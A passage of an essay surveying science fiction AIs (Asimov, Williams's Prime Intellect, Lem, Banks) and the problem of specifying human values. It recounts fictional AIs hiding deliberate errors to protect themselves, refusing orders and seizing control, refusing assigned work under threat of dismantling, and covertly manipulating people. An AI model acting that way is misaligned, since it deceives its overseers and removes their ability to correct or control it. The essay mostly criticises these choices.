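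Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects sabotage. He discovers that several people who have suffered from the errors belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that its members are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to suppress the Society. Calvin tells him that disobedience can't be the cause, because the Machines expect some of it and allow for it when they work out the next instruction. She believes that the Machines made the errors on purpose, to move their opponents out of important posts.

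According to Calvin, the Machines have widened the First Law from human beings to humanity. If humanity depends on the Machines, losing them would harm it, so they must protect themselves. They do this as gently as they can. An executive loses his job, for example, and a company shrinks a little. When Byerley asked a Machine about the errors, it replied only that the matter admitted of no explanation. Calvin thinks it kept quiet because people would be unhappy, and their pride hurt, if they knew that machines were directing their future.

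In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin says that only the Machines can tell what kind of life is best for humanity. It might be life in cities, or on farms with fewer people. The characters no longer try to specify what is good for people, and they trust the Machines to have found out.

Calvin has little evidence for her theory. The Machines never confirm it, and she arrives at it by reading apparent mistakes as signs of a deeper plan. By this reasoning, no mistake could count against the Machines, because a real fault in the steel figures would look the same to her. The secrecy makes this worse, because people who don't know what the Machines are aiming at can't tell them that they have got it wrong.

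Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic forces, climate and war had always decided matters. She is partly right, but the Machines, unlike a drought, have a view of what people ought to want and are able to consult them. They could have asked people whether they would accept a little more poverty in return for running their own affairs, but they had already classed the question as harmful.

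"... That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) explains what became of the Machines. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, in *That Thou Art Mindful of Him*, the story is set more than a century after Calvin's death, when the Machines have solved Earth's ecological crises and people have grown even more hostile to robots. The Machines are gone by then. Once the crises were over, they decided that they had become a crutch that would harm the people who relied on it, and that the First Law therefore required them to end their own service.

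In the 1950 story the Machines concluded that losing them would harm humanity, but by the 1974 story they had concluded, under the same First Law, that keeping them would. Changed circumstances could reconcile the stories, since people in a crisis may need help that would weaken them later. But the Law doesn't specify when help becomes harmful, or how much poverty or disorder is worth accepting for the sake of independence. The Machines decided this themselves both times, without giving anyone else a say. Their withdrawal is self-limitation in the sense that they judged for themselves that dependence was harmful. Once they had, the First Law required them to withdraw.

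The story's main plot concerns another undefined word, "human". The company that makes robots wants to sell them on Earth, where they will meet children, fools and criminals, and it can't have them obey everybody equally. It asks a robot called George Ten to work out whose orders deserve obedience. He and his predecessor, George Nine, agree that a robot should prefer the orders of educated, principled and rational people and ignore superficial matters such as skin colour. They then notice that they are themselves very educated, principled and rational, and that having metal bodies is superficial. They conclude that they are the human beings whose orders matter most. Each step sounds reasonable, and the Three Laws remain in force throughout.

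### The Zeroth Law

Calvin only guessed that the Machines had extended the First Law. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots state the extension and argue about whether they can use it. One of them, R. Daneel Olivaw, looks human and once worked with the detective Elijah Baley. On his deathbed, Baley told Daneel to think of one person's life as a thread in a tapestry and not to grieve too much over its loss. Daneel develops this idea into the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm.

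Daneel's friend R. Giskard Reventlov can read and alter minds. Giskard finds the Zeroth Law attractive but doesn't know how to apply it, because a robot can see whether a person is bleeding but can't observe humanity as a whole. The two robots wish for "laws of humanics" that would describe people as exactly as the Three Laws describe robots.

Giskard then has to decide without them. Two men from Aurora, one of the rich worlds settled long ago by people who now depend on robots, plan to make the Earth's crust slowly more radioactive. One wants to ruin the planet within about a decade, but the other has set the machinery to take about a century and a half. Giskard stops the men but lets the slower process run. He reasons that Earth holds its people back, and that if they have to leave it gradually, they will settle the galaxy and humanity will be stronger.

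The harm is certain and enormous, although slow enough for people to escape, while the benefit depends on a prediction about thousands of years of history. Giskard can't be sure he is right, and the conflict destroys his brain. Before he stops working, he passes his mental powers on to Daneel.

The father in "Robbie" trusted that a robot would break down before it could do harm, but Giskard breaks down only after he has let the process continue, so his doubt kills him without saving the Earth. Waiting wouldn't have helped him either, because he could have learned whether the plan worked only by letting it happen or by seeing how humanity fared without it. He could have asked the people of Earth how they felt about losing it, but he never does. He had some reason not to, since they too would have been guessing about the distant future, but they knew how much they cared about their home.

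The novelists Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin later wrote authorized sequels in which robots split into factions over the Zeroth Law. Some robots reject it and keep to the original First Law, but disagree about which part of that law matters more. One group stresses the ban on injury and wants robots to stay out of human politics in case they do harm without meaning to. Another stresses the ban on allowing harm through inaction and wants robots to govern openly and protect everyone from war and disaster. A few robots propose a law above the Zeroth that protects all sentient beings, arguing that Daneel has been sacrificing robots and aliens for the sake of humans.

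### Two repairs: psychohistory and Galaxia

Daneel survives for about twenty thousand years and secretly guides human history. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986) he admits that he and other robots could never decide in practice what the Zeroth Law required. He explains that "Humanity is an abstraction," so injury to it cannot be estimated the way injury to a person can.

One of his repairs is *psychohistory*, a mathematical science for predicting how very large populations will behave, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), Daneel, in disguise, pushes the young mathematician Hari Seldon to develop it. Daneel hopes to use it to work out which actions would help or injure humanity.

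Psychohistory might have helped Giskard estimate how likely people were to settle the galaxy if they lost the Earth. He would still have had to judge whether a settled galaxy was worth the loss, because a forecast of what people will do doesn't establish what would be good for them. Seldon's science has another drawback for a robot that wants to serve people. Its predictions fail if the population knows about them, so the people concerned can't discuss the plan or object to it, and Daneel would have less chance of learning what they thought of the future he foresaw.

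His other solution is to change humanity itself. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), Golan Trevize, a politician in exile, comes to a planet called Gaia, where the people, animals, plants and even rocks share one consciousness. Its people hope to extend this consciousness to the whole galaxy, creating what they call *Galaxia*. Trevize later discovers that Daneel was behind Gaia. If humanity became a single organism rather than an abstraction, Daneel could judge an injury to Galaxia as he would an injury to one person.

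Merging humanity into one mind has some merit as a way of specifying human values. Humanity's good is hard to state partly because people disagree and nobody knows how to combine their wishes. A merged humanity could settle the disagreement internally and tell Daneel the result. Members of Gaia also keep some individuality. Bliss, the Gaian woman who travels with Trevize, has her own personality and opinions, though she also speaks for the planet.

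But that definition becomes available only after people have merged into Galaxia, and Daneel needs it most before then, when he has to decide whether merging would harm them. Once it exists, Galaxia will presumably be glad to exist, as Williamson's lodger was happy after his operation, but its approval can't show that the people who went into it had wanted this. Daneel proposes to put a being whose good he can measure in the place of beings whose good he couldn't. That looks more like replacing humans than specifying what they value, even if Galaxia remembers being them.

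Daneel seems to see the difficulty, because he leaves the choice to Trevize, who has an unusual gift for reaching correct conclusions from too little evidence. Gaia asks Trevize to choose between three futures: a new empire built on the military power of the Foundation, the society that Seldon established; an empire steered by a hidden group of psychologists who can influence minds; and Galaxia. The Laws prevent Daneel from imposing so great a change when he can't be certain that it is harmless, and Gaia lives by a similar rule. Trevize is under no such law, so he can choose while still unsure, something that destroyed Giskard.

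A better reason to have a human being decide is that the decision belongs to humanity, as the one about the valley belonged to the townspeople. Trevize's choice barely respects this. He is one man deciding for a galaxy that doesn't know there is a decision to make, and he was picked by Gaia for his accuracy, not elected. He chooses from options he didn't draw up, one of which is a project of Daneel's. But Gaia doesn't tamper with his mind, because that might spoil his gift for judging correctly, so at least his answer is his own.

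Trevize chooses Galaxia without knowing why. He dislikes the idea of giving up his separateness, and he spends *Foundation and Earth* looking for his reason. At the end he concludes that psychohistory assumes humans are the only intelligent species that matters, and that a divided humanity might not survive an invasion from another galaxy. This security argument doesn't establish whether people would be better off merged if nobody ever invaded. In the last lines Trevize remarks that at least no such enemy is already among them, and avoids looking at Fallom, a child from a planet whose people have altered themselves so much that they hardly count as human.

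Asimov therefore ends the sequence with Trevize, a human who can give the right answer but can't explain it. As a solution to value specification, this reflects how people judge, since most people are better at recognizing what they value than at stating it. But it isn't much use to a machine that has no one like Trevize, or that can't tell his gift from mere confidence.

### Prime Intellect

Roger Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, wrote the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002. It is about what the Three Laws would do to a machine with no limits on its power. Lawrence, a computer scientist, builds the Laws so deeply into his machines that they probably couldn't speak or reason without the Laws. One of his early models tells a reporter that it would save a drowning murderer before Lawrence if the murderer were closer to the shore. Its successor,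 Prime Intellect, has faster hardware that exploits a loophole in quantum mechanics. After a gunman shoots at Lawrence in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to let Lawrence appear on stage again. When he tries to order it to, it answers that it can't obey. Lawrence is annoyed but also pleased, since the First Law is supposed to outrank the Second.

Prime Intellect then learns to use the loophole to alter matter directly. It finds a woman called Caroline whose heart has stopped, and the First Law obliges it to save her and to go on increasing its power. It eventually converts the universe into a more efficient form inside itself, an event called the Change. Nobody can die any longer, and everyone can have almost anything. Prime Intellect has also switched off about four hundred worlds of alien life and keeps them in storage, because their inhabitants might one day threaten people.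 Lawrence's definition of "human" left aliens out. When Caroline confronts him nearly six hundred years later, he tells her that the machine saw "A very small risk of a very great harm," which makes its treatment of the aliens an extreme example of Bostrom's point about small risks.

Lawrence can no longer change the machine, but he can still watch it think. For each possible action it calculates what Williams calls an Action Potential:

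*A* = (impact under the Law of acting) / (impact under the Law of not acting).

Prime Intellect has to act when the Action Potential, *A*, falls below 1. The Action Potential for reversing the Change was once 37. It fell to about 12 in a single step when Caroline took revenge on an old enemy and drove her insane, and it has since gradually fallen to 4.6. By Prime Intellect's estimate, a reversal would still do 4.6 times as much harm as leaving things alone.

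It drifts because Prime Intellect isn't sure what a human being is. It used to recognize people by their bodies, their DNA and their use of language. After the Change, some people turned into animals or gave up bodies altogether. Others, including Caroline's enemy, got the machine to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and have done nothing else since. Lawrence believes it now treats a human as something that starts in a human body and keeps wanting things from the machine. Caroline points out that this is circular, because the Laws set out what the machine must do for humans, and humans are whoever the machine does things for. If the people who spend all their time having their pleasure centres stimulated are no longer human, the Change has in effect killed them, and Prime Intellect is responsible.

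Caroline sees an opening and speaks to the machine directly. It can't answer her, but the number on Lawrence's screen changes as she talks.

| What Caroline or Lawrence does | *A* for reversing the Change |
|---|---|
| Before she speaks | 4.6 |
| Caroline says that she hasn't considered herself human since the Change, because people need something to struggle for | 3.8 |
| She says that some people might become human again if it were reversed, but that it is too late for others | 3.2 |
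| She compares direct pleasure to a black hole that no one leaves, and says that more people will fall in | 2.8 |
| She says that everybody will fall in eventually | 1.4 |
| She concludes that the Change will cause more death than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence says that he agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence orders the machine to start stimulating his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

The claim about eternity causes the largest drop. Suppose each person has a one in ten thousand chance each year of asking for the fatal stimulation. After six hundred years about 94 per cent would still be themselves, so the danger would look minor, but after a hundred thousand years only about one in 22,000 would be left. Caroline's conclusion follows if the chance never falls to zero for anyone. She gives no evidence for that, and some people might never ask, however long they lived.

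She also passes over a more modest remedy, which is for Prime Intellect to refuse to provide the stimulation. She tells it that it will have to help people into the black hole because they will order it to. But the First Law outranks the Second, and the machine had refused an order from Lawrence when it thought his life was in danger. It could refuse these orders too if it came to believe that the stimulation killed people. It had already restricted the contracts under which people die violently for sport, which forbid it to rescue them before the end. After Caroline's revenge showed how such a contract could destroy someone's mind, the machine would accept new ones only with a time limit. A similar restriction on direct pleasure would have answered much of her case and left the universe running.

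Lawrence's two contributions differ from hers. His agreement adds no argument, but the machine learns from it what its maker thinks, and a machine unsure about people has some reason to consider that. His final order is closer to a demonstration. He asks to become one of the lost, so the machine can see the prediction starting to come true.

Argument brings Prime Intellect close to 0.999, the threshold at which it must reverse the Change, and an order takes it the rest of the way, but neither persuades it to stop. Lawrence has already warned Caroline that it doesn't have the resources to reverse the Change. He has also explained how he expects it to fail. When a copy of the program meets an unresolvable conflict, it keeps assigning more processors to the conflict, and each crashes in turn until none are left. Normally a higher copy restarts it, but the copy that listens to Lawrence is the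 highest, so nothing can restart it. The house and palm trees on Lawrence's island disappear, the sky boils and the machine breaks apart.

Prime Intellect stops because it malfunctions, although an argument caused the malfunction. With enough resources, it would have followed the same reasoning and carried out the reversal, and one could fairly say that Caroline had talked it out of ruling the universe. Instead, it never decides to give up its power. It resembles Speedy more than the Machines, because two considerations balance each other and the mechanism has no good way to handle that. The rule also has a flaw that better hardware wouldn't fix. It treats 0.999 exactly as it would treat 0.001, so a difference of a tenth of one per cent can compel the most drastic act available. The formula compares only acting with not acting, and leaves out gathering more evidence or asking a third person.

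In the last chapter, Caroline and Lawrence wake up young and naked on an Earth with no other people and nothing made by people. They have children, grow old and die there. If this Earth is real, the reversal killed billions of people. Williams later planned a sequel in which two new characters succeed where Caroline and Lawrence failed. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, he says the sequel starts from the assumption that everybody wakes up inside the machine's universe at the end of the last chapter, though he warns that it won't be quite so simple. In that version, Prime Intellect never stopped, and it gave Caroline and Lawrence the empty Earth, as it had given them other things, because they wanted it.

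## Powerful minds that decline to run other people's lives

Prime Intellect's First Law would never have let it leave people alone, but an equally powerful machine without that law could choose not to intervene. Stanisław Lem and the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks both imagined such minds. Lem's stopped helping anybody, while Banks's mostly leave their own citizens alone but interfere in other societies and keep count of the results.

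### The Highest Possible Level of Development

"Altruizine" is another of Lem's comic tales about the constructors Trurl and Klapaucius. It first appeared in the collection *Polowanie* in 1965, according to BookBrainz's entry for *Altruizyna*. In it, Klapaucius finds a race that has reached the Highest Possible Level of Development. These beings are nearly omnipotent but spend their time lying in the sand because they have realised that trying is pointless, according to the page on *The Cyberiad* at All The Tropes, a fan wiki. They tried to make other civilisations happy and failed. They now believe that nobody can force happiness on a civilisation, which has to struggle to build its own society.

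They answer that their help went wrong, and that help of this kind has to go wrong because the struggle is part of what makes a society good for the people in it. If this theory is true, it would justify their idleness even if they had never tried to help. The reported failure alone might only mean that they were bad at helping.

### The drug that shares feelings

In one of Lem's stories, Bonhomius, a hermit who wants to make the whole universe happy, gets hold of a drug called Altruizine. According to its leaflet, the drug copies whatever one person feels into everybody within fifty yards, even through walls and hedges. Its discoverer expects self-interest to produce brotherhood, though the makers accept no responsibility if it doesn't. A happy man's neighbours will share his happiness and so wish him well, and if he gets hurt they will rush to help him in order to stop their own pain.

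Bonhomius tries the drug on a community of humans. A crowd gathers outside the house of a newly married couple to share their wedding night. People turn on their sick and unhappy neighbours and drive them away.

The leaflet is right that people will act to stop the pain they share, but a man with toothache also stops hurting his neighbours if he moves fifty-one yards away or dies, and either may be quicker than finding a dentist. Compassion includes wanting the other person to be better off, whereas the drug only makes people want his pain to stop. The discoverer never noticed the difference because the two wishes usually go together in ordinary life. The genie that Muehlhauser and Helm imagined, which minimises suffering by killing everyone painlessly, likewise ends pain without making anyone better off.

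The number of people within range also matters. Suppose two hundred villagers live within fifty yards of one another, and ten of them are in pain on a given day. With the drug, all two hundred feel the pain of all ten at once, and nobody is well enough to nurse the others properly. In principle they also share the contentment of the hundred and ninety who were healthy, but those people are no longer content because they now feel the pain too.

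Bonhomius probably feels none of this himself, because he is a robot and the leaflet describes the drug as effective for "homoproteinates", creatures made of protein.

### Other ways of making people happy

Lem returned to the problem for decades and tried a different method each time. One was to give people what they ask for. In "A Good Shellacking", also in *The Cyberiad*, Trurl presents Klapaucius with a Machine to Grant Your Every Wish, but it is a fake with Trurl hiding inside. In *Cybernetics and a Humanistic Fiction*, Rothfork (1977) argues that technology could not grant every wish anyway, because people barely understand where their wishes come from.

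A helper could ignore people's wishes and work on their feelings directly. At the start of Lem's *In Hot Pursuit of Happiness*, Trurl complains that he and Klapaucius have never produced Absolute Happiness, and he sets out to manufacture it. His unit of measurement is the relief a person feels after walking four miles with a nail in his boot and then removing it. He builds a machine that delights in looking at anything. By Trurl's measure it is a great success, but a being that finds everything equally delightful has no reason to do one thing rather than another, even to pull someone out of a river. Trurl should have seen the problem when he chose his unit, since the relief depends on the nail having hurt first.

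Lem's *On the Genesis of Wizja Lokalna* (1986), a set of notes he wrote in 1979 while working on a novel, describes a rich country whose government measures how much ecstasy a person's nerves can carry in a lifetime. The supply of pleasures turns out to exceed that capacity, so the government uses new technology to enlarge people's capacity. Those who receive all this joy behave rather like people under torture.

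The same country tries to make its citizens good as well as happy. It gives the environment enough intelligence to absorb every evil deed, so nobody can hurt anyone. People respond by trying to murder one another. They want to defeat the surroundings that force them to do good, and have no particular interest in their victims' deaths. Suicide attracts them for much the same reason. Kobiela (2022), in *Betryzacja i etykosfera*, compares this environment with "betrization", a treatment in Lem's earlier novel *Return from the Stars* (1961) that makes people incapable of violence. Betrization avoids the rebellion because it changes what people want to do as well as what they can do. But it also removes their taste for risk, and by the time of the novel hardly anyone sees the point of flying to the stars.

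Together, these stories form an argument that happiness can't be imposed. Most people want to be happy about something, such as a friend's affection or a piece of work that went well. A helper who produces the feeling directly separates it from those things. One who compels good behaviour removes the choice that made the behaviour worth admiring. One who grants wishes relies on people to know what would make them happy, which they don't. So every method changes or destroys part of what people wanted, and the helper finds out which part only afterwards.

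The argument is strong against Absolute Happiness but much weaker against ordinary help. Klapaucius concedes this when he reminds Trurl of Bonhomius's failure. He says no machine can create happiness, but one can ease the cares of life, see justice done and rekindle dying suns. None of these requires a definition of happiness, only basic knowledge of what people want, such as not to freeze.

### Lem on government by machine

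Lem wrote about the same questions without jokes in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long treatise on the future of intelligence and technology. *The Book No One Read*, in Nautilus, describes it as a secular counterpart to Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*. Under the heading of "electrocracy", Lem considers a machine that regulates a whole society. He expects it to be a black box whose inputs and outputs people could observe, but whose reasoning would be too complex to follow. It could therefore steer people without their recognising it, much as Asimov's Machines did with their deliberate errors.

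A machine regulator could keep a society prosperous and stable, yet its citizens would be unable to object to a decision because they wouldn't know that anyone had made one. This danger exists even if the machine doesn't want power and makes no mistakes. Better values would not be enough to solve it, because the regulator would also have to leave some matters alone, or at least tell people what it was doing.

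Elsewhere in the book, Lem describes restraint as a decision by a whole civilisation. He thinks knowledge may accumulate faster than scientists can deal with it, and that a civilisation facing this might "encyst", closing itself off inside an artificial world it has built. He treats this as one possible outcome among several and doesn't recommend it. The beings in the sand have also stopped dealing with everything outside, though in their case because they had run out of things worth doing.

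### How the Minds treat their own citizens

Banks set most of his science fiction in or around the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Its most powerful members are the Minds, AIs that inhabit starships and the huge artificial rings called Orbitals. Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, says that the Minds govern the worlds where citizens live, and that the Culture's philosophy is liberalism on the largest possible scale. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because liberals usually want the governed to have some control over those who govern them.

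In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) writes that the Culture has no laws. Anyone may propose a ballot on any subject, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, has one vote. A supervising machine then usually carries out the decision. Humans aren't needed to run a starship, and Banks describes their status aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Even the most arrogant ship, though, at least pretends to listen if they ask for a detour to watch a supernova.

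The Culture's machines rarely use force, and they use it to protect people from one another, leaving them free to take their own risks. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. Williamson's humanoids would have operated on him, and on anyone at risk of hurting himself even slightly.

The Minds still need to find out whether this arrangement suits people, and Banks describes two ways they could do so without asking. Citizens can change sex over about a year, so if society treated one sex better, its numbers would grow until the imbalance became embarrassing. They also have glands that release drugs into the blood on command, without addiction or a hangover. If most of them chose to spend their lives in a stupor, the Culture would know that something was badly wrong with real life.

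Watching people's choices is an attractive way for a machine to learn what they value. People don't have to put their values into words, and they act on their preferences even when those preferences are unsettled. But if the numbers drift, the machine can tell only that something is wrong, not what it is. The method is also limited by the options people have. A citizen who has never imagined a different kind of society can't show by his choices that he would have preferred it.

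The Minds sometimes manipulate even their own citizens. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Special Circumstances, the Culture's espionage service, wants Gurgeh, a brilliant game-player, to visit a cruel empire that chooses its rulers by a game. A drone secretly working for Special Circumstances tempts him to cheat in a match at home, then blackmails him into going. Gurgeh's success at the empire's game helps bring the empire down. His life is probably richer for it, but the Minds chose that life for him without telling him.

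### Thoughts they don't read

Minds could learn far more about people by reading their brains, but in *Excession* (1996) Banks makes this the closest thing they have to an absolute prohibition. Any ship has the equipment to do it from a distance, but almost none will without permission. The exception is the *Grey Area*, which the other ships despise and call by an obscene nickname. The Culture has no laws, so the ship is punished through their contempt. In his essay, Banks lists not being spoken to and not being invited to parties among the usual penalties.

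The *Grey Area* is a good test of the taboo because it uses the forbidden power for something close to justice. It searches the memory of an old man who took part in a genocide and has lived comfortably ever since, then makes him experience his victims' suffering in his dreams. Many readers will feel that he deserves it, but the other Minds still object. Minds are usually sure they have good reasons, so a rule that allowed exceptions whenever a Mind was sure would protect nobody.

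Whether or not Banks intended it, the taboo on mind-reading also preserves the Minds' reason to consult people. A Mind that read everyone's thoughts would lose most of the reason the robot in the off-switch game has for asking what humans want. Because the Minds stay out of people's heads, they can still learn something from votes and conversations.

### The Simming Problem

In *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), a Mind that is considering interfering in another society can try to predict the results by simulating the society and testing each plan on the copy. The Minds call the difficulty with this the Simming Problem. People react to events because they think and feel, so an accurate simulation has to contain individuals who do something very like thinking and feeling. If a plan leads to a war, those individuals suffer in it, and switching off the simulation afterwards kills the survivors. The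 Minds therefore avoid the most detailed simulations and fall back on other methods, including one they call Just Guessing.

In Lem's *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, Trurl meets a deposed tyrant called Excelsius and builds him a miniature kingdom of tiny subjects to rule. Trurl comes home pleased, because Excelsius is satisfied and the tyrant's former subjects are safe. Klapaucius is appalled that he gave a sadist a whole civilisation to torment for ever. Trurl protests that it is only a model. Klapaucius answers that the tiny subjects do suffer, because Trurl built them to behave in every way as if they did.

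The Simming Problem makes finding out first less valuable, because the downside of investigating, *c* in the river example, now includes whatever the simulated people go through. Suppose a Mind expects a war that will kill ten million, and runs a hundred detailed simulations to find a way to prevent it. If a million people die in each, the research has killed a hundred million. A mind that takes this seriously has to act, or decline to act, while knowing less than it could.

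### Why the Minds stay

Some of the Culture's neighbouring civilisations, which Jacobs describes as the Sublimed, have left the physical universe altogether. In *Look to Windward* (2000), Banks writes that several species have tried to build a perfect AI, with none of its makers' prejudices and attachments, and that a perfect AI always Sublimes immediately. The Minds remain because their designers leave some of the Culture's character in them. Banks says something similar in the essay, where other AIs design the Minds, within broad limits, to want to live and experience things, and to enjoy their own thinking.

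So the Minds' interest in people is partly inherited, but their restraint is still self-limitation because they could do otherwise. In Banks's universe, a machine built with no values of its own leaves before its makers can consult it. This counts against trying to solve the problem of specifying human values by building such a machine and trusting it to work out the right ones. Banks's claim is fictional and he offers no mechanism for it, but it is at least plausible that a mind with no attachments would have no more reason to stay with its makers than to go.

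Boredom also restrains the Minds. Banks says an AI would find the idea of filling the universe with copies of itself mad, ludicrous and dull. He thinks any self-respecting AI would want an interesting universe, which means a varied one that it doesn't fully understand. That preference gives an AI a reason not to turn everything into paperclips, but it doesn't protect people, since an AI could also find a war interesting.

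### Interference by statistics

Contact, a branch of the Culture, deals with other civilisations. According to Banks's essay, it tries to help them develop their own potential without drawing away their best people or turning them into small copies of the Culture. In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) recalls a friend comparing the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand, where any breed released into the streets reverts to the same universal dog within a couple of generations. The comparison suggests that Contact's last aim may be optimistic, because a society that meets a richer and freer one will tend to copy it, even if Contact doesn't intend it.

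According to an appendix to *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Contact justifies its careful interference with statistics showing that it improves people's lives without damaging their society as a whole. The same appendix puts the casualties of the Culture's war with the Idirans, a religious empire, at 851.4 billion, with a margin of error of 0.3 per cent. The total includes machines, weighted by how sentient they were. Banks is surely making fun of the precision, but the Minds would consider it a duty to count the deaths they cause this precisely.

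In *Look to Windward*, the Culture secretly manipulated the politics of the Chelgrians, another species, to weaken their caste system, and the reform led to a civil war that killed billions. The Culture admitted responsibility and apologised. It continued to interfere elsewhere because, even counting this disaster, its interventions had done more good than harm overall.

Good figures also need a comparison with societies that received no help. In Banks's novella *The State of the Art* (1989), a Contact ship spends most of 1977 studying Earth. Crew member Diziet Sma argues that the Culture should step in to prevent the misery she has seen. The Culture decides to leave Earth alone as a control, so that Contact can compare its history with those of similar worlds. This meets the condition that waiting should teach somebody something, but the people of Earth bear the harm without knowing that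 anyone is studying them. In a drug trial, by contrast, doctors ask the control group's permission and stop the trial if the drug proves clearly better.

### Failed help as proof or as cost

Lem's idle beings and the Minds have both seen help go wrong. The beings take this as proof that such help can't work, while the Minds weigh the failures against the successes.

The beings' thirty failures do not prove that making a civilisation happy is impossible. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, all thirty would still fail about 4 per cent of the time, so the failures make a chance higher than one in ten unlikely but do not rule it out. They may still be a good reason to stop. At a one in ten chance, another attempt is worthwhile on average only if a success does more than nine times as much good as a failure does harm. The beings could have given that reason without claiming impossibility.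 They claim it because of their theory about happiness, which concerns only happiness that somebody imposes.

The Minds have a different difficulty because somebody has to decide what their figures measure. Suppose that ninety-nine interventions save a billion lives each and the hundredth kills five billion, for a net gain of 94 billion lives. If the Minds counted only lives, many people would accept that total, although the families of the five billion might ask what right strangers had to risk those lives. But Contact claims to improve the quality of life, and measuring that requires weights for equality, tradition, safety and independence. Under Berlin's pluralism, there are no correct weights. The Minds can use statistics to show that a caste system has weakened, but their conviction that this is an improvement comes from the Culture and predates the figures. They are probably right about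 castes, but another society's customs could be harder to judge.

The standard objection to non-intervention is that a mind able to prevent suffering is responsible for the suffering it allows. Someone who watches a child drown in a shallow pond can't excuse himself by saying he didn't push her. The objection is especially strong in the case of the beings in the sand, who could apparently stop any war in the universe with almost no effort.

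The beings' best reply is that remaking a civilisation is unlike pulling a child out of a pond. The rescued child is still the same child with the same life ahead of her, whereas a remade civilisation has different people with different wants, and Lem's stories give many examples of how badly that can go. A society that receives its peace and justice from outside may also never learn to maintain them. These are good reasons not to pour Altruizine into a well, but poor reasons not to rekindle a sun, which Klapaucius counts among the things one can do. To justify refusing even that, the beings would have to claim that small rescues always grow into large ones, because each leaves some further misery that they could also prevent. Prime Intellect's rescues did grow that way, but only because its First Law didn't let it stop. A being without such a law could stop after a small rescue.

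Banks's best reply is that the Minds accept responsibility for the outcome whether or not they interfere. They agree that inaction has victims, so they interfere where they expect to do more good than harm. This approach is more humane than the idleness of Lem's beings, and it explains why the Chelgrians at least got an apology. But the Minds answer mostly to one another. The Culture's citizens can call a vote, but the Chelgrians had no vote and learned of the interference only after the war.

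Mixed motives make this worse. Banks says that citizens who have everything would find enjoyment alone slightly empty, and that Contact's good works let them feel useful indirectly. A civilisation that needs to help has a reason to overestimate how much others need its help. Contact itself compiles the statistics that are supposed to correct for this.

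## Minds that stop their own growth

The idle beings in "Altruizine" and Banks's Minds decide what to do with power they already have. A machine can also decline to become more powerful, and its reasons may have little to do with people. It may doubt that it would survive the change, a doubt Stanisław Lem built a theory around in *Golem XIV*. It may also doubt that the improved mind would still want what it wants now. This is the successor problem, and some recent writers on AI risk think it could slow the growth of real machines.

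### A strategist that turned to philosophy

Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. The English translation is in his *Imaginary Magnitude* (1985). *Golem XIV* is written as a series of lectures by a supercomputer, with a foreword and an afterword by two scientists who worked with it.

*Potwór z Massachusetts* ("The Monster from Massachusetts"; Bereś, 2015) reconstructs the history behind the lectures. The Pentagon wants an electronic commander for total war, and its engineers develop computers that can improve themselves. The early models perform well, and in 2020 one of them, Golem VI, routs the West Point staff in manoeuvres. But the machines also keep assessing the intelligence of the generals and politicians above them, usually with humiliating results.

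The project collapses when three new machines start up and all refuse to do the work. Golem XIV announces that it has no interest in military matters, and it does not relent when the Pentagon threatens to dismantle it. Honest Annie, whose name comes from "annihilator", doesn't speak to anyone. The third machine, Supermaster, tells the army that military questions are trivial compared with questions about the nature of being, and that universal disarmament would be the best guarantee of peace. The army dismantles it at once. The government, which has spent about 300 billion dollars on the project, gives the two remaining machines to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hoping to learn something useful from them.

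Golem has no emotions and doesn't want power. *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* (Owczarek, 2019) describes it as pure reason whose only aim is knowledge. Golem puts on a personality when it talks to people, as a courtesy to its hosts. Lem later explained that writing the lectures had led him to think a brain could exist without a personality, and that simulating a personality would constrain Golem's mind.

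### Zones of silence

In its last lecture, Golem presents a theory of how minds grow, which it calls toposophy. A mind can keep learning forever at its own level, but to think in a new way it has to rebuild itself. Between levels it must cross a "zone of silence", where its old functions fail before the new ones work. It can't tell beforehand whether it is entering a tunnel to the next level or a trap. Golem XIII, an earlier model, got stuck, while Honest Annie came through and is now so far above people that they can't hear her.

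Golem can't settle the question by research, because the calculations it commissions about the barriers reveal only general laws. It compares this to studying the whole history of life on Earth to predict life on another planet. You could probably work out that something like plants and animals would appear, but not what they would look like. Asking Annie doesn't help either, because what she tells it adds nothing to its own guesses.

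Waiting could help the machine with the river resolve its doubt, but Golem could stay at the edge of the zone for a thousand years without finding out what lies beyond it. People below the zone can learn even less, because a mind that got through and a mind that got stuck may sound the same to them.

Lem also gives Golem a limit it didn't choose, which is that a growing mind needs more and more energy. Golem says a mind in the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and one in the eighteenth would turn the continents into lava, so minds that want to keep growing must leave their planets. In Golem's account, some eventually become stars and let themselves collapse into black holes, perhaps to find out whether anything lies outside the universe.

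Golem would like to go the same way. It seems to be pausing before a risk it intends to take, and it does not prefer safety to knowledge.

The theory is ingenious, but Lem offers no evidence that real minds grow this way. Bereś quotes him comparing himself to a forger who knows his banknotes aren't genuine, and admitting that he had faked the certainty of Golem's claims. In a 1972 letter that appears in Lem.pl's *The Selfish Gene*, he tells his translator that he can say things through the computer that he wouldn't otherwise dare to say.

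### Why Golem leaves people alone

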